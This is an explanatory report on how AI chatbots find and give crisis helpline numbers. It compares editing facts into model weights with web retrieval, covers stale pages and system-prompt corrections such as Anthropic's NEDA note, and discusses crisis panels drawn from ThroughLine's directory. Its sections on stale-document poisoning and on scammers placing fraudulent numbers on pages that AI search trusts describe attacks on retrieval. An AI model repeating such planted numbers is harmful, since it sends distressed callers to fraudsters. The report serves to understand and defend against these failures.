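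*Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that retrieval supplements what a model has learned, whereas editing should overwrite particular facts and leave others alone. It cites a survey that found retrieval unsuitable for such targeted updates. The distinction matters if the model keeps giving the old number despite the new one in the prompt, which is more likely when the training text repeated the old number very often. Otherwise, it makes little difference to a caller whether the old number is still in the weights.

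*Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) presents LightEdit, a newer method that tries to stop a model from giving its old answer. LightEdit retrieves the relevant correction, adds it to the question, and lowers the probability of the original answer as the model writes. It outperformed existing methods for long series of edits on three benchmarks. Although it is one of the better recent answers to the problems of weight editing, it relies largely on retrieval and does not rewrite the fact in the weights.

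None of these comparisons used phone numbers or crisis messages, but supplying the fact as text consistently worked better than editing it into the weights. Copying digits from a prompt is also probably easier for a model than recalling them exactly.

### Who can apply an edit

Only the developer can edit the weights of a closed model such as Claude or GPT-6, and the edit would affect every product built on that model, including those in other countries. If correcting one helpline's details also changed the model's answers about another helpline, that error would reach the users of all those products.

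An operator who runs a downloadable model can edit it, but has to repeat the work with each new model because the same fact corresponds to different weights. A method that works on one model may also fail on another, as happened with Phi-3 and Gemma 2. The operator should also test the exact file that users will run. Kumaresan and colleagues published compressed versions of Agaram for ordinary computers, and in a test reply the smallest gave the number of slippers in a pair as 12, where the full model gave 2.

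If India replaced 14416, the developers of Agaram could publish a corrected model the same day, but copies already downloaded would keep the old number. The footer would also keep it in copies of the chat program that people run on their own computers. An application that loads its crisis numbers from a website the developer maintains would show the new number the next time it connected.

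## Retrieval experiments and reports of wrong numbers found online

Retrieval avoids the main problems of weight editing, because the model can copy a current number from a page instead of recalling it. But the answer then depends on whether the product searches and what it finds. Many web pages are out of date, and since 2025 journalists and security researchers have reported AI search answers that sent callers to scammers.

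### From a question to a phone number

Suppose someone in Kansas City has been telling a chatbot about an eating disorder and asks, at 8pm on a Tuesday, "who can I call tonight?" A product with web search takes roughly six steps to answer, though it may repeat or combine some.

| Step | What should happen | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to search | The model starts a search because helplines change | It answers from its weights |
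| Forming the query | It looks for an eating disorder helpline that is open on a Tuesday night | It leaves out the problem or the hour |
| Inferring the place | It takes the city from the conversation, the account or the internet address | It assumes another place, or none |
| Ranking pages | The search engine puts current, genuine pages first | Outdated or fraudulent pages come first |
| Reading | The model finds the number, the hours and any notice of closure | It sees only a short extract |
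| Answering | It gives the page's number, digit for digit | It gives an old number from its weights, or no number |

In this example, the charity that took over NEDA's old number closes its line in the evening, so the person needs a service that answers at night, such as 988.

Researchers have tested most of these steps, but with questions about news, office-holders and medicine rather than helplines. The best evidence on location is still Hart's test from London, in which ChatGPT and Gemini gave numbers based on his IP address.

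### How much search helps

In 2023, Bing Chat, which could search, gave 988 when two rivals gave another number. *FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) measured the benefit of search on a larger scale. Its 600-question test, FreshQA, includes questions about facts that never change, questions about facts that change within a year, and questions with a false premise. Without search, GPT-4 correctly answered at most 15% of the questions about fast-changing or recent facts. Adding Google results and a few worked examples to the prompt raised its overall accuracy by 32.6 percentage points when graders looked only at the main answer, and by 49.0 points when any false or outdated detail counted as a failure.

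The gain has since shrunk because models know more without searching. *Decoupling Search from Reasoning* (Aboah Boateng, MacDonald and colleagues, 2026) tested five later models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, on a sample of FreshQA. On average, the models answered 56.4% of questions correctly without search and 72.6% with their developers' own search tools, a gain of 16.2 points that still left more than a quarter of the answers wrong. The comparison with the earlier study is rough because the two used different models and grading, and the correct answers to some questions had changed between them.

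FreshQA's average understates the value of search for a helpline that changed its number last month, since the model's weights can't contain the new one. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025, since updated with tests from August 2026) used 288 questions whose answers had changed after the models' cutoffs, such as who now runs a company. With search available, accuracy ranged from 60.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 71.4% for GPT-5, and models got every question wrong when they didn't search.

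Search may do little to improve longer advice. *PanCanBench* (2026) found that search did not significantly improve the answers of either Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 to questions about pancreatic cancer. With search, the models sometimes left out critical information that they had included without it. A model could omit a helpline number in the same way.

### Whether the model searches

Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, tested when commercial models choose to search. They wrote 400 multiple-choice questions, half about news from 17 and 18 November 2025 and half about well-known facts. They split the news questions by whether they contained a time cue, such as a year, "recent" or "today".

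| Share of questions on which the model searched | News, with a time cue | News, no time cue | Well-known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 98% | 82% | 1% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 99% | 77% | 1% |
| Mistral Small | 34% | 2% | 0% |

Mistral Small was right 38 of the 39 times it searched. On the 152 news questions where it didn't search, it chose "not enough information" 90 times, although its search tool could probably have found the answer.

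The researchers told the models to search only for current or obscure information, but a coding error meant GPT-5 mini never received that instruction, so comparisons between products are unreliable. The effect of the time cue is more convincing because it appears within each of the three products in the table. A fourth, Claude 3.5 Haiku, showed no such effect. It searched on 62% of the news questions with a cue and 66% of those without, though the researchers had not verified their measure of its searches. They could not measure how often the fifth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, searched. Someone who asks for "the number of the eating disorder helpline" needs the current number but gives no time cue.

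A changed helpline may be harder for a model to handle than breaking news, because the model already has an old answer. Kale's questions are closer to the helpline case. The four models skipped the search on 6% to 13% of them, even though the questions used the present tense and often included words such as "currently".

An operator can avoid missed searches by making the product search every time someone asks for a referral. In Kale's test this would have cost about a cent a question. However, *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search made models more accurate on questions that had an answer but worse at declining those that had none. Someone in a town with no night shelter might therefore get the name of an unsuitable one. Models declined more often when the search results contained evidence that no answer existed, so a plain statement in a local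 directory that the town has no shelter would help.

### Search terms and short extracts

Kale also had two annotators sort a sample of wrong answers by cause. For three of the four models, poor search terms caused 39% to 45% of the failures, and outdated or inadequate sources caused 40% to 48%. Only 11% to 16% occurred because the model misreported a good source. (The published shares for the fourth model, GPT-5, add up to more than 100%.)

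A much simpler design did better. Kale sent each question to Google, had the model summarise the titles and extracts of the first two results, and then had it answer from the summary.

| Model | Built-in search | Simple Google search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 68.4% | 87.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60.8% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 90.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.2% | 88.1% |

Part of the improvement came from searching every time. GPT-5 mini searched on 87.5% of the questions. If it had searched on all of them with the same success, it would have scored about 78%, so missed searches explain about half of its gap. They explain only about a fifth of Claude Sonnet 4.6's gap, and the rest must come from the search terms, the sources or how the model used them.

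The simple design worked because each question named its subject. "Who can I call tonight?" would be a poor Google query if the user had mentioned an eating disorder and their city only earlier in the conversation. An operator who takes control of the search also has to build the query from that conversation.

A model's accuracy can depend on its search tool. In *LiveNewsBench* (2026), GPT-5.2 was 16% more accurate with its developer's search tool than with the researchers' tool, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 42% less accurate with its developer's tool. The models also relied more on the short extracts in search results than on full pages. This is risky for a page like the saved copy of NEDA's contact page, because an extract could include the phone number at the top but cut off the notice below it.

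Search can also make a model overconfident. Kale asked the models to state their confidence in each answer about older facts. The average gap between GPT-5 mini's stated confidence and its accuracy grew from 10 points without search to 27 points with it. An operator therefore can't rely on the model's stated confidence to catch a bad search.

### Old pages among the results

A search for NEDA's helpline in 2026 could turn up contradictory pages. The Steinberg Institute and the Kansas City 211 directory still listed it as open, while the University of North Carolina reported that it had closed. The National Alliance for Eating Disorders had announced in 2023 who took over the number, but a search engine that favours recent pages would rank the Kansas City entry, dated April 2026, above that announcement.

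*HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a search engine returns outdated pages. The researchers compared monthly copies of Wikipedia to find facts that had changed, then built a search engine that covered both the old and new versions of the articles. When the engine ignored dates, its top five results included a document with the current answer 87.1% of the time and one with an outdated answer 88.4% of the time. Favouring newer documents cut the outdated figure to 49.5%, but also lowered the current figure to 70.2%.

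The researchers then tested how adding one outdated passage affects a model that also has the correct one. They gave the models today's date and the date of each passage, and told them to prefer the most current information. The table compares results with and without the outdated passage. Both cases included two irrelevant passages.

| Model | Correct, no outdated passage | Correct, one outdated passage | Wrong, no outdated passage | Wrong, one outdated passage |
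|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% | 80.8% | 4.3% | 14.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% | 68.5% | 4.9% | 19.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.2% | 53.7% | 4.1% | 19.9% |

In the remaining cases, the models expressed uncertainty. The order of the passages also affected accuracy, but no order was best for every model. Putting the newest passage first raised Llama 70B's accuracy to 88.0% and lowered Qwen's to 40.8%. When the search returned only outdated passages, the models gave more wrong answers than when it returned nothing relevant, because they stopped answering "I don't know".

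Ouyang and colleagues note that their old documents are earlier versions of the same articles, whereas outdated pages on the real web are more varied. Helpline listings may resemble the experiment's documents more than most web pages do, since many listings copy the same few lines.

Larger, newer models have the same weakness. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform rules where official guidance had reversed. They counted only questions that a model answered correctly without any document. In a stress test, a single outdated document led GPT-5.5 to give wrong answers to 74 of the 83 medical questions it had answered correctly.

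The wording of the prompt made a large difference. On about 50 questions each, an outdated document overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. When the researchers told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge, the shares rose to 66% and 75%. Operators often give similar instructions to stop a model from making things up. These instructions are sensible if the documents are current, but they make an outdated one much more harmful.

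Ahmed and colleagues also found that telling models when guidance stopped applying helps them avoid outdated answers. They gave models the same old guidance and dated the question either before or after the guidance lapsed. The dates alone changed the answers only modestly. When the prompt also stated when the guidance had lapsed, a large Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and a large Llama model switched in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less.

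This suggests that a charity closing a helpline should keep the old page online and state beside the number when the line closed and what replaced it. If the charity deletes the page, a search engine may find only outdated copies on other sites. A search tool can also reorder results by date, but this reduced the errors by only 4.6 to 10.0 points when the dates were accurate. Wrong dates could move the outdated page up.

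Some chatbots also save notes from earlier conversations, and these notes may include a number that has since changed. The benchmark *StaleBench* (2026) tests whether a system that has stored both an old and a new fact retrieves the new one.

### When the page and the model disagree

When a model retrieves a page, its answer may still come from either the page or its memory, and either can be wrong. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested this in *ClashEval* with 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and news. They asked each question without a document, then with the correct document, and then with altered versions of it. The table shows how often each model chose the wrong answer when either its memory or the document was right, but not both.

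| Model | Accepted a wrong document | Kept its own wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 49.0% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 5.7% |

The models were much more likely to accept a bad document than to reject a good one. They rejected wrong values more often when the values were implausible. In one example, the correct maximum dose of a drug was 30 mg and GPT-4o's own answer was 20 mg. It accepted a document that gave 45 mg, but not one that gave 300 mg. Models can't catch wrong phone numbers this way, because a wrong number of the right length looks as plausible as the right one.

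Other experiments have found very different rates at which models follow supplied text over their own memory, and *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to the quality and amount of that text. In one earlier study, researchers swapped a name in a passage, and models kept their own answer 47% of the time. In another, which used fluently written passages, models followed the text 96% of the time. When given 50 to 100 passages, they answered from memory less than 3.6% of the time. A model would therefore probably repeat a false helpline number that appeared on many well-written pages.

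Newer models can still be misled. *Three Regimes* also cites a test in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions it should have answered from its own knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt contained plausible false text. *SealQA* (2025) found that leading models with search tools were still vulnerable to noisy results, and that more computing time for reasoning often didn't help.

One partial remedy is to make the model set out the conflict before it answers. In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) had a model give its own answer and the document's answer separately, then identify the claim on which they differed. When the researchers swapped a name in the document, this method scored 88.0%, compared with 79.3% for a simple warning about conflicts. In their harshest test, with common misconceptions added to the prompt, ordinary retrieval scored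 15.0%.

There is some evidence that models are more likely to ignore supplied text about facts that change. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that a fact's changeability was the strongest and most consistent predictor of a model not following the text. Most of ClashEval's questions were about fixed facts, so the low rates at which its models ignored supplied text might not apply to helplines. But Ahmed and colleagues tested only facts that had changed, and their models followed an up-to-date document in 97% to 100% of trials. Together, these results suggest that a page with a wrong number is a bigger danger to callers than a model that ignores a correct one.

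### Fraudulent customer service numbers

Scammers were getting false numbers into search results before AI answers became common. Ovide (2024), in *Don't trust Google for customer service numbers. It might be a scam*, found apparent impostors of the airline Delta and the cryptocurrency company Coinbase in a prominent box on Google's results page.

The problem then spread to AI Overviews, the summaries that Google generates for many searches. In August 2025 the Washington Post reported on a real estate developer who had searched for Royal Caribbean, the cruise company, and called a number in an AI Overview. According to Slashdot's *Google's 'AI Overview' Pointed Him to a Customer Service Number*, he gave his card details to a knowledgeable "representative" and noticed suspicious charges the next day. The Post's reporter found the same number in both Google and ChatGPT, where scammers appeared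 to be using it to impersonate other cruise lines. Slashdot's *Google's AI Overviews Led Users Astray* (2025) describes a similar case involving Swiggy, an Indian food delivery company. Google replied that it was "aware" of the issue, had "taken action" against the numbers identified and was working to improve its results.

In September 2026 three Israeli security researchers, Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz, reported active campaigns that impersonated 374 well-known brands, mainly airlines, travel sites and banks. The figure counts the brands scammers targeted and doesn't measure how often chatbots gave false numbers. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) also reports that Google classed the report as "out of scope" for its programme that rewards people for finding security flaws. OpenAI closed it as "not reproducible", on the grounds that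 a model's answers vary. Most of the impersonated companies that responded said the matter was not theirs to fix because nobody had broken into their systems.

OpenAI is right that answers vary, but that is a weak reason to close a report. If a chatbot gives a scammer's number to one user in 50, someone who repeats the question once probably won't see it, and the scammer will still reach many people.

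Scammers place false numbers on pages that search systems are likely to trust. Some of these pages are on hacked university, charity or government websites, so a respectable web address doesn't prove that a number is genuine. Agreement between pages doesn't prove it either, because the same scammer may have written all of them. Globes reports that saved copies elsewhere can continue to supply a false number after the original page is removed.

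A customer may reach a scammer because a genuine number has stopped working. Couch-Friedman (2026), in *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results*, describes a traveller who needed to change a Swiss International Air Lines booking for six people. The number on her tickets was disconnected, and she waited more than an hour on the airline's web chat. She searched Google, called the number it displayed and authorised what turned out to be a $4,500 charge. American Express flagged the charge as suspicious and did not approve it.

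None of these reports involves a crisis line. Crisis lines usually don't charge callers, so it is less obvious how an impostor would make money from posing as one than from posing as an airline. But a crisis line's number is no harder to fake, and a caller in distress may be less likely to notice the deception. The reassigned hotline numbers in Maine and New Jersey show that callers seeking help can reach a business that exploits them even when nobody planted a false number.

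### Open web or closed collection

An operator can let the product search the whole web or limit it to a closed collection of pages that someone has checked. Kale recommends separate, controlled retrieval for medical and legal uses, where the operator needs to restrict and audit the sources.

ClashEval's results for GPT-4o give a rough idea of how much the quality of the pages matters. When only the model's memory was right, it answered correctly 32.7% of the time. When only the document was right, it answered correctly 90.3% of the time. Let m be the chance that the model already knows a helpline's number, and q the chance that the page it retrieves is wrong. If the model is always right when both sources are right and always wrong when both are wrong, then:

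chance of a correct number = m(1 − q) + 0.327mq + 0.903(1 − m)(1 − q)

The values of m and q in the table are illustrative.

| Helpline | From the weights alone | Open web, 10% of pages wrong | Closed collection, 1% of pages wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known national line | 98% | 93% | 99% |
| Small local line | 30% | 85% | 92% |

Search greatly improves the answer for the small helpline in both cases. For the well-known line, searching the open web makes the answer worse, because the model too often replaces a correct number with a wrong one. With one page in ten wrong, search lowers accuracy for any number the model already gets right more than about 92% of the time. The formula also assumes that errors in memory and on the page are independent, but in practice both often come from the same old listings, so search would probably help somewhat less.

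A closed collection keeps out pages planted by strangers, but it can still be out of date. An operator who copied the Kansas City directory would copy its outdated entry for NEDA. Someone has to maintain every page, which is practical for 170 national crisis lines but much harder for every shelter and clinic in a large country. An operator could keep the crisis lines in a closed collection and search the web only for local services it doesn't cover.

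### Delays, outages and search switched off

Search adds a few seconds to a reply. Aboah Boateng and colleagues at the delivery company DoorDash built a system that sits between a model and several search companies. On 500 questions, GPT-4o averaged 4.6 seconds per reply with a fresh search. When they ran the same questions again, the system reused saved results for 99.4% of them and the average fell to 1.5 seconds.

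If a system saves results for a week, it may give callers a helpline's old number for up to a week after the number changes. DoorDash's system sets a different expiry time for each kind of question, so an operator could give crisis lines a short one, because waiting three more seconds does less harm than getting an old number.

If one search company fails to respond, the system tries the next on a list. If they all fail, it returns an empty result, and the model may answer from its weights without any notice that the search failed. An operator can store a short list of crisis numbers in the product so that they are available without an outside search.

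Some products never search the web. Programmers who use a model through the developer interface usually have to turn search on, and a downloaded model may run on a computer with no internet connection. Pathirage and Srijomkwan also tested their five models without search. The models chose "not enough information" on 43% to 77% of the news questions, compared with at most 0.5% of the questions about well-known facts, so they could to some extent tell when they lacked an answer. However, the researchers listed that option with every question, and a real conversation does not. A model that learned a helpline's old number may also be less likely to decline to answer than these models were with news they had never seen, because it can give the old number.

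## What operators' prompts, directories and legal duties show

An operator can write current information into its product instead of relying on search. Anthropic has done this for NEDA's helpline, the American eating disorder line that closed in 2023. The system prompts for its Claude apps tell the model to suggest the National Alliance for Eating Disorders instead, "because NEDA has been permanently disconnected". Anthropic publishes these prompts with their dates, so outsiders can see when it added the correction and how long it has kept it.

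### When the NEDA correction arrived

The Claude Opus 4.5 prompt dated 18 January 2026 does not include the correction about NEDA's helpline (Anthropic, *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5*, 2026). The correction first appears 18 days later in the Claude Opus 4.6 prompt (Anthropic, *System Prompts*, 2026), 32 months after the helpline closed.

| Model | Date of prompt | Stated knowledge cutoff | Months from closure to cutoff | NEDA correction |
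|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 January 2026 | End of May 2025 | 24 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | End of May 2025 | 24 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 February 2026 | Start of August 2025 | 26 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | End of January 2026 | 32 | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | End of June 2026 | 37 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9 November 2026 | End of May 2026 | 36 | Yes |

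On 9 November, Anthropic kept the correction in its new prompt for Opus 5. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8 system prompts* (2026) and *Claude Opus 4.6 system prompts* (2026) show that it also kept the correction for those two older models.

Every cutoff in the table falls at least two years after the helpline closed, so the models wouldn't need the correction if they reliably knew about everything before their cutoffs. A later cutoff can't explain why Opus 4.6's prompt has the correction and Opus 4.5's doesn't, because both models have the same cutoff. Anthropic most likely added the correction because someone there saw Claude recommend the old helpline. Such a mistake would fit the laboratory evidence that many old pages can outweigh a few new ones in a model's training.

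None of this proves that the models would get the answer wrong without the correction. Anthropic doesn't explain in the prompts why it added the correction, and people who write prompts often carry text over from one version to the next. Fable 5.1 might correctly answer that the helpline closed even if the correction were removed.

Someone could settle the matter cheaply by asking each model 100 times, with search off and no system prompt, which eating disorder helpline to call in the United States, and then repeating the test with the correction added. If none of a model's 100 replies without the correction named NEDA's helpline, its true rate of naming that helpline would probably be below 3%.

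### What the correction leaves out

The correction names a charity but doesn't give its phone number, so Claude still has to recall it or search for it. The correction also omits opening hours, although the Alliance's helpline closed each evening at the time it took over NEDA's callers.

The instruction to suggest the Alliance whenever Claude suggests eating disorder resources doesn't mention a country, so a user in Leeds who asks for help with an eating disorder could get the name of an American charity. A model might make an exception for someone who has said they are in Britain. In Hart's test from London, Claude gave American crisis lines until he told it where he was.

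"NEDA has been permanently disconnected" also describes what happened poorly. NEDA closed its helpline but still exists as a charity, so a user who asks about its other work could wrongly be told that the whole organisation has gone. The Alliance announced in 2023 that calls to the old number would redirect to its own line, so the number wasn't simply disconnected either. The correction can also go out of date. If the Alliance closed its helpline, or NEDA opened a new one, Claude would keep giving the old advice until somebody at Anthropic edited the prompt.

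The early versions got the new charity's name slightly wrong, as "National Alliance for Eating Disorder". Anthropic's Fable 5.1 prompt had the right name by September, as did the November prompt for Opus 4.6. The mistake was harmless, but it shows that operators make copying errors too.

A better entry would contain the number, the country, the hours, the source and the date someone last checked it. An entry might read "United States, eating disorders: National Alliance for Eating Disorders, (866) 662-1235, weekdays 9am to 7pm Eastern, from the charity's announcement of November 2023." The date would show both the model and the next person to edit the prompt that the entry is three years old and needs checking.

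Anthropic's November prompts are stricter about children's medicines than about helplines. Under them, Claude must look up the product's label before giving a dose for a child. If it can't find the label, it must not give a number from memory and should refer the parent to the label, a pharmacist or a doctor. For helplines, the instruction is only to give "the most accurate, up to date information available". That instruction is reasonable, but a model can't follow it if it can't detect that its information is out of date.

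### Products the correction doesn't reach

Anthropic's *System prompts* states that these updates do not apply to the Claude API, the company's developer interface. A university that builds a student support chatbot on Claude gets the same model as the Claude app but not the correction. Its staff would have to know that NEDA's helpline had closed and write their own instruction.

The correction may not reach every model in Anthropic's own app either. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, noted in September that the page for Claude Haiku 4.5 had two prompts, the later one from 18 January. The correction first appeared elsewhere after that date, so Haiku 4.5 had probably gone without it for months. Opus 4.6 did better, and it shows an advantage of this method. Its training cutoff is May 2025, but Anthropic could change what it tells users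 in November 2026 without retraining it.

The published prompts are also incomplete. Willison found that Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code and Claude Cowork, its tools for programming and office work. When he asked Fable 5.1 about a rule that wasn't in the published prompt, its reply described further blocks of instructions for features such as search and memory. A correction missing from the published text could be in one of those blocks.

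Anthropic's published safety tests don't show whether the correction works, because the company runs them without the system prompt. In one set of long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic judged 86% of Claude Opus 4.5's responses appropriate, compared with 56% for Opus 4.1. The criteria included whether Claude offered resources without being overbearing, but Anthropic did not report how many of the phone numbers were right. The results are still useful to companies that use the API, since their products start without Anthropic's prompt.

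### How many corrections fit in a prompt

The model reads the system prompt in every conversation, even when the topic has nothing to do with helplines. The sentence about NEDA is 28 words long, so a similar one for each of 170 countries would add about 4,800 words. A list of only countries, names and numbers would need perhaps ten words per entry, or 1,700 words, which a current model can easily handle. But a directory of 100,000 local shelters and clinics would take about a million words, far too many to include each time.

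The operator doesn't have to include the whole list. If the product already knows that the user is in France, an ordinary program can add only the French entry. The best place for it is near the end of the prompt, because AI companies can process a prompt's opening once and reuse the result in other conversations, but only up to the first word that differs. Willison thinks this is why Anthropic puts the current date near the end of its prompt.

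Long prompts may also reduce quality. The Decoder reports that Anthropic cut 80% of the system prompt for Claude Code. Tariq Shihipar, who works on the product, said that "this new class of models want a smaller system prompt" and that examples tend to constrain them. This is one employee's account of a programming tool. A phone number is a different kind of instruction, because even a very capable model can't work out a number that changed last week. But an operator trimming a prompt could easily delete a correction whose purpose nobody remembers. Keeping referral facts in a separate file, with the reason for each entry, would make that less likely.

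For drug users, Fable 5.1's prompt instead names three harm-reduction websites where Claude can send people for information it won't give itself. According to Willison, this was the first published Claude prompt to include web addresses outside Anthropic's own sites. A site's owner can update it without any change to the prompt, so an address usually stays useful longer than a fact copied from the page. But an address can change hands, so somebody has to check from time to time that the site still offers harm-reduction information.

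### From a message to a crisis panel

Instructions in a prompt only shape what the model writes. Many chatbot apps also display a crisis panel, a box of helplines beside or above the conversation. The model doesn't write the panel, so it can't introduce swapped digits or old numbers there.

While Claude answers a user, Anthropic's classifier, a small AI model that sorts text into categories, scans the conversation for signs of suicidal thoughts and for fiction centred on suicide or self-harm. If it flags the conversation, the app works out the user's rough location and looks up the country in a helpline directory. A banner then offers ways to chat with a trained person, call a helpline or see other local services. Anthropic's examples are Life Link for Japan, Samaritans for the United Kingdom, and 988 for the United States and Canada.

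ChatGPT has a similar system. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* and OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* describe the two.

| | Claude | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| What can trigger it | A conversation that touches on distress, suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Text the user types, or a page open in OpenAI's Atlas browser, that may relate to distress |
| What the user sees | A banner with helplines, or a tool for making a safety plan | A small message such as "Help is available", with local helplines |
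| How the app chooses helplines | By the user's location | By the user's location |
| Who supplies them | ThroughLine | ThroughLine |

Neither company explains how it determines a user's location. Apps usually estimate it from the IP address, which gives the right country for most people.

The panel and the prompt cover different needs. Anthropic built its classifier for suicide and self-harm, so a user who calmly asks where to get help with an eating disorder may never see the panel. That person depends on the model's reply, which in turn depends on the NEDA correction. The panel is also the wrong tool for some emergencies. OpenAI warns on its page that crisis lines are not for overdoses or injuries that need treatment, and directs people to an emergency service in those cases. A person who has already taken an overdose could see a panel of crisis lines when they need an ambulance.

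Anthropic's safety plan is less likely to contain outdated facts. It is a short personal guide to warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact, which the user makes in about five minutes with a tool from Koko, a nonprofit. The user already knows these people, so no one has to maintain a directory of their numbers. The tool is available in nine languages, but not in Turkish, Hindi or Arabic.

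### Who checks the directory

ThroughLine runs the public directory Find A Helpline and sells access to its data. Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026) reports that the people behind ThroughLine are developing a tool in New Zealand. The tool would direct ChatGPT users who show violent extremist tendencies to deradicalisation support from people and chatbots.

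To count as a helpline in the directory, a service must be free, available without an appointment, anonymous and confidential, and it must offer emotional support from a human being. Tessa, the chatbot that NEDA planned to offer when its helpline closed, would not have qualified. ThroughLine then uses a nine-point system to check whether each candidate is legitimate and active, and includes only those that pass at least stage seven.

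Staff then verify the details by working with each service directly, according to ThroughLine's *Connect your global community to real-time crisis support in 100+ countries*. This is much better than comparing web pages, because the service knows its own number and hours. It could also catch changes that a test call would miss, such as a line that has stopped answering at night. The weakness is that details can change between checks, so an operator should ask ThroughLine how often it contacts each service and what happens to an entry if nobody replies.

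On the same page, the company says that half of the information on some commonly used helpline websites is out of date. This is a sales claim, and the company doesn't name the websites. It is also hard to reconcile with the illustrative rates used earlier. If 5% of entries changed each year, an unmaintained list would take about 14 years to become half wrong, and at 13% it would take a little over five. The claim could still be true if the lists were very old, if the company counted broken links, or if small helplines change much faster than national ones.

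ThroughLine says its directory lists 1,300 services, sorted into 23 topics. Anthropic says the directory covers more than 170 countries. That averages fewer than eight services per country, and large countries probably have many more. In a country with only one or two entries, the app may be able to offer only a general line, a line meant for a different problem, or no line at all.

OpenAI and Anthropic both use ThroughLine, so a single correction or mistake in its directory can reach users of both companies. A user who checks a number from ChatGPT against the banner in Claude may be reading the same entry twice.

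How fast a corrected number reaches users depends on whether the operator links to the directory or copies it. Anthropic links to claude.findahelpline.com, which ThroughLine maintains, so a user who follows the link sees the new number as soon as ThroughLine enters it. If an operator copies the directory into its own product once a month, a changed number could stay wrong for a month.

It is less clear who is responsible for a wrong entry. ThroughLine's *Terms of Use* (2025), which cover its public website, say that the company isn't responsible for the services it links to and that visitors use the site at their own risk. A company that pays for the data may have a contract with stronger promises, but a person who calls the number has only the public terms.

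### Google, Meta and Character.AI

Van Meter and colleagues got identical notices from Gemini, so Google may also attach prepared text. The numbers Google gave Hart matched his location.

In October 2024 Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, announced a pop-up that would direct users to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, an American service. It would be triggered by certain phrases about suicide or self-harm. A year later Character.AI still pointed Hart to American lines when he wrote from London.

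Meta said in August 2025 that it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm with teenagers and to send them to expert resources instead. Such training can teach a model when to refer someone, but the model still needs a source for the number it gives. An operator that relies on the model's behaviour alone has no separate panel to show when the model misses signs that someone needs help.

### When no panel appears

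A panel with correct numbers doesn't help if the classifier fails to recognise that someone is in danger. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that Transluce found most models too willing to help with farewell notes and suicide-related creative writing, even when users showed clear signs of distress. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, said models "aren't great at detecting that" and help anyway.

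Transluce was describing the models that write the replies. A separate classifier could do better on the same conversations, and Anthropic trained its classifier to flag fiction about suicide, which should help it catch disguised requests. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, in describing its panel, says in what share of at-risk conversations the panel appears.

The two hypothetical detectors below show why detection involves a trade-off. The arithmetic uses OpenAI's estimate, also cited in NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), that about 1,500 in every million weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

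| Per million weekly users | At-risk users who see the panel | At-risk users who don't | Other users who see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% of at-risk users, flags 0.1% of others | 1,350 | 150 | about 1,000 |
| Catches 99% of at-risk users, flags 1% of others | 1,485 | 15 | about 10,000 |

The second detector misses far fewer people, but about 87% of its panels go to users outside the at-risk group. Some of these users will be novelists or students, and others will be unhappy people who could use a helpline anyway. It makes sense for an operator to accept many false alarms, because an unneeded panel is briefly annoying, while a missing one could lead to a death. Anthropic likewise writes that it would "rather offer support when it's not needed". However, people who see the panel too often may learn to ignore it.

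Anthropic limits repetition by not showing the banner again for about two hours. Someone who dismisses it at ten o'clock and becomes desperate at eleven won't see another. The directory page is still available, but they would have to remember it or scroll back. The model's own reply matters most during those two hours, and Rein and colleagues found that replies late in a conversation sometimes omit a referral that an earlier reply included.

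A missed detection can matter a great deal when a user has confided in nobody else, because the chatbot may then be the only place where a referral could appear. NPR reported on a young woman, Rottenberg, who had told nobody but ChatGPT about her suffering. Her mother learned of it only months after her daughter's death, when Rottenberg's best friend found the conversations on Rottenberg's laptop.

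### Travellers and VPNs

A panel selected by IP address can show the wrong country's helplines to someone using a VPN or an employer's network, even if the directory is up to date.

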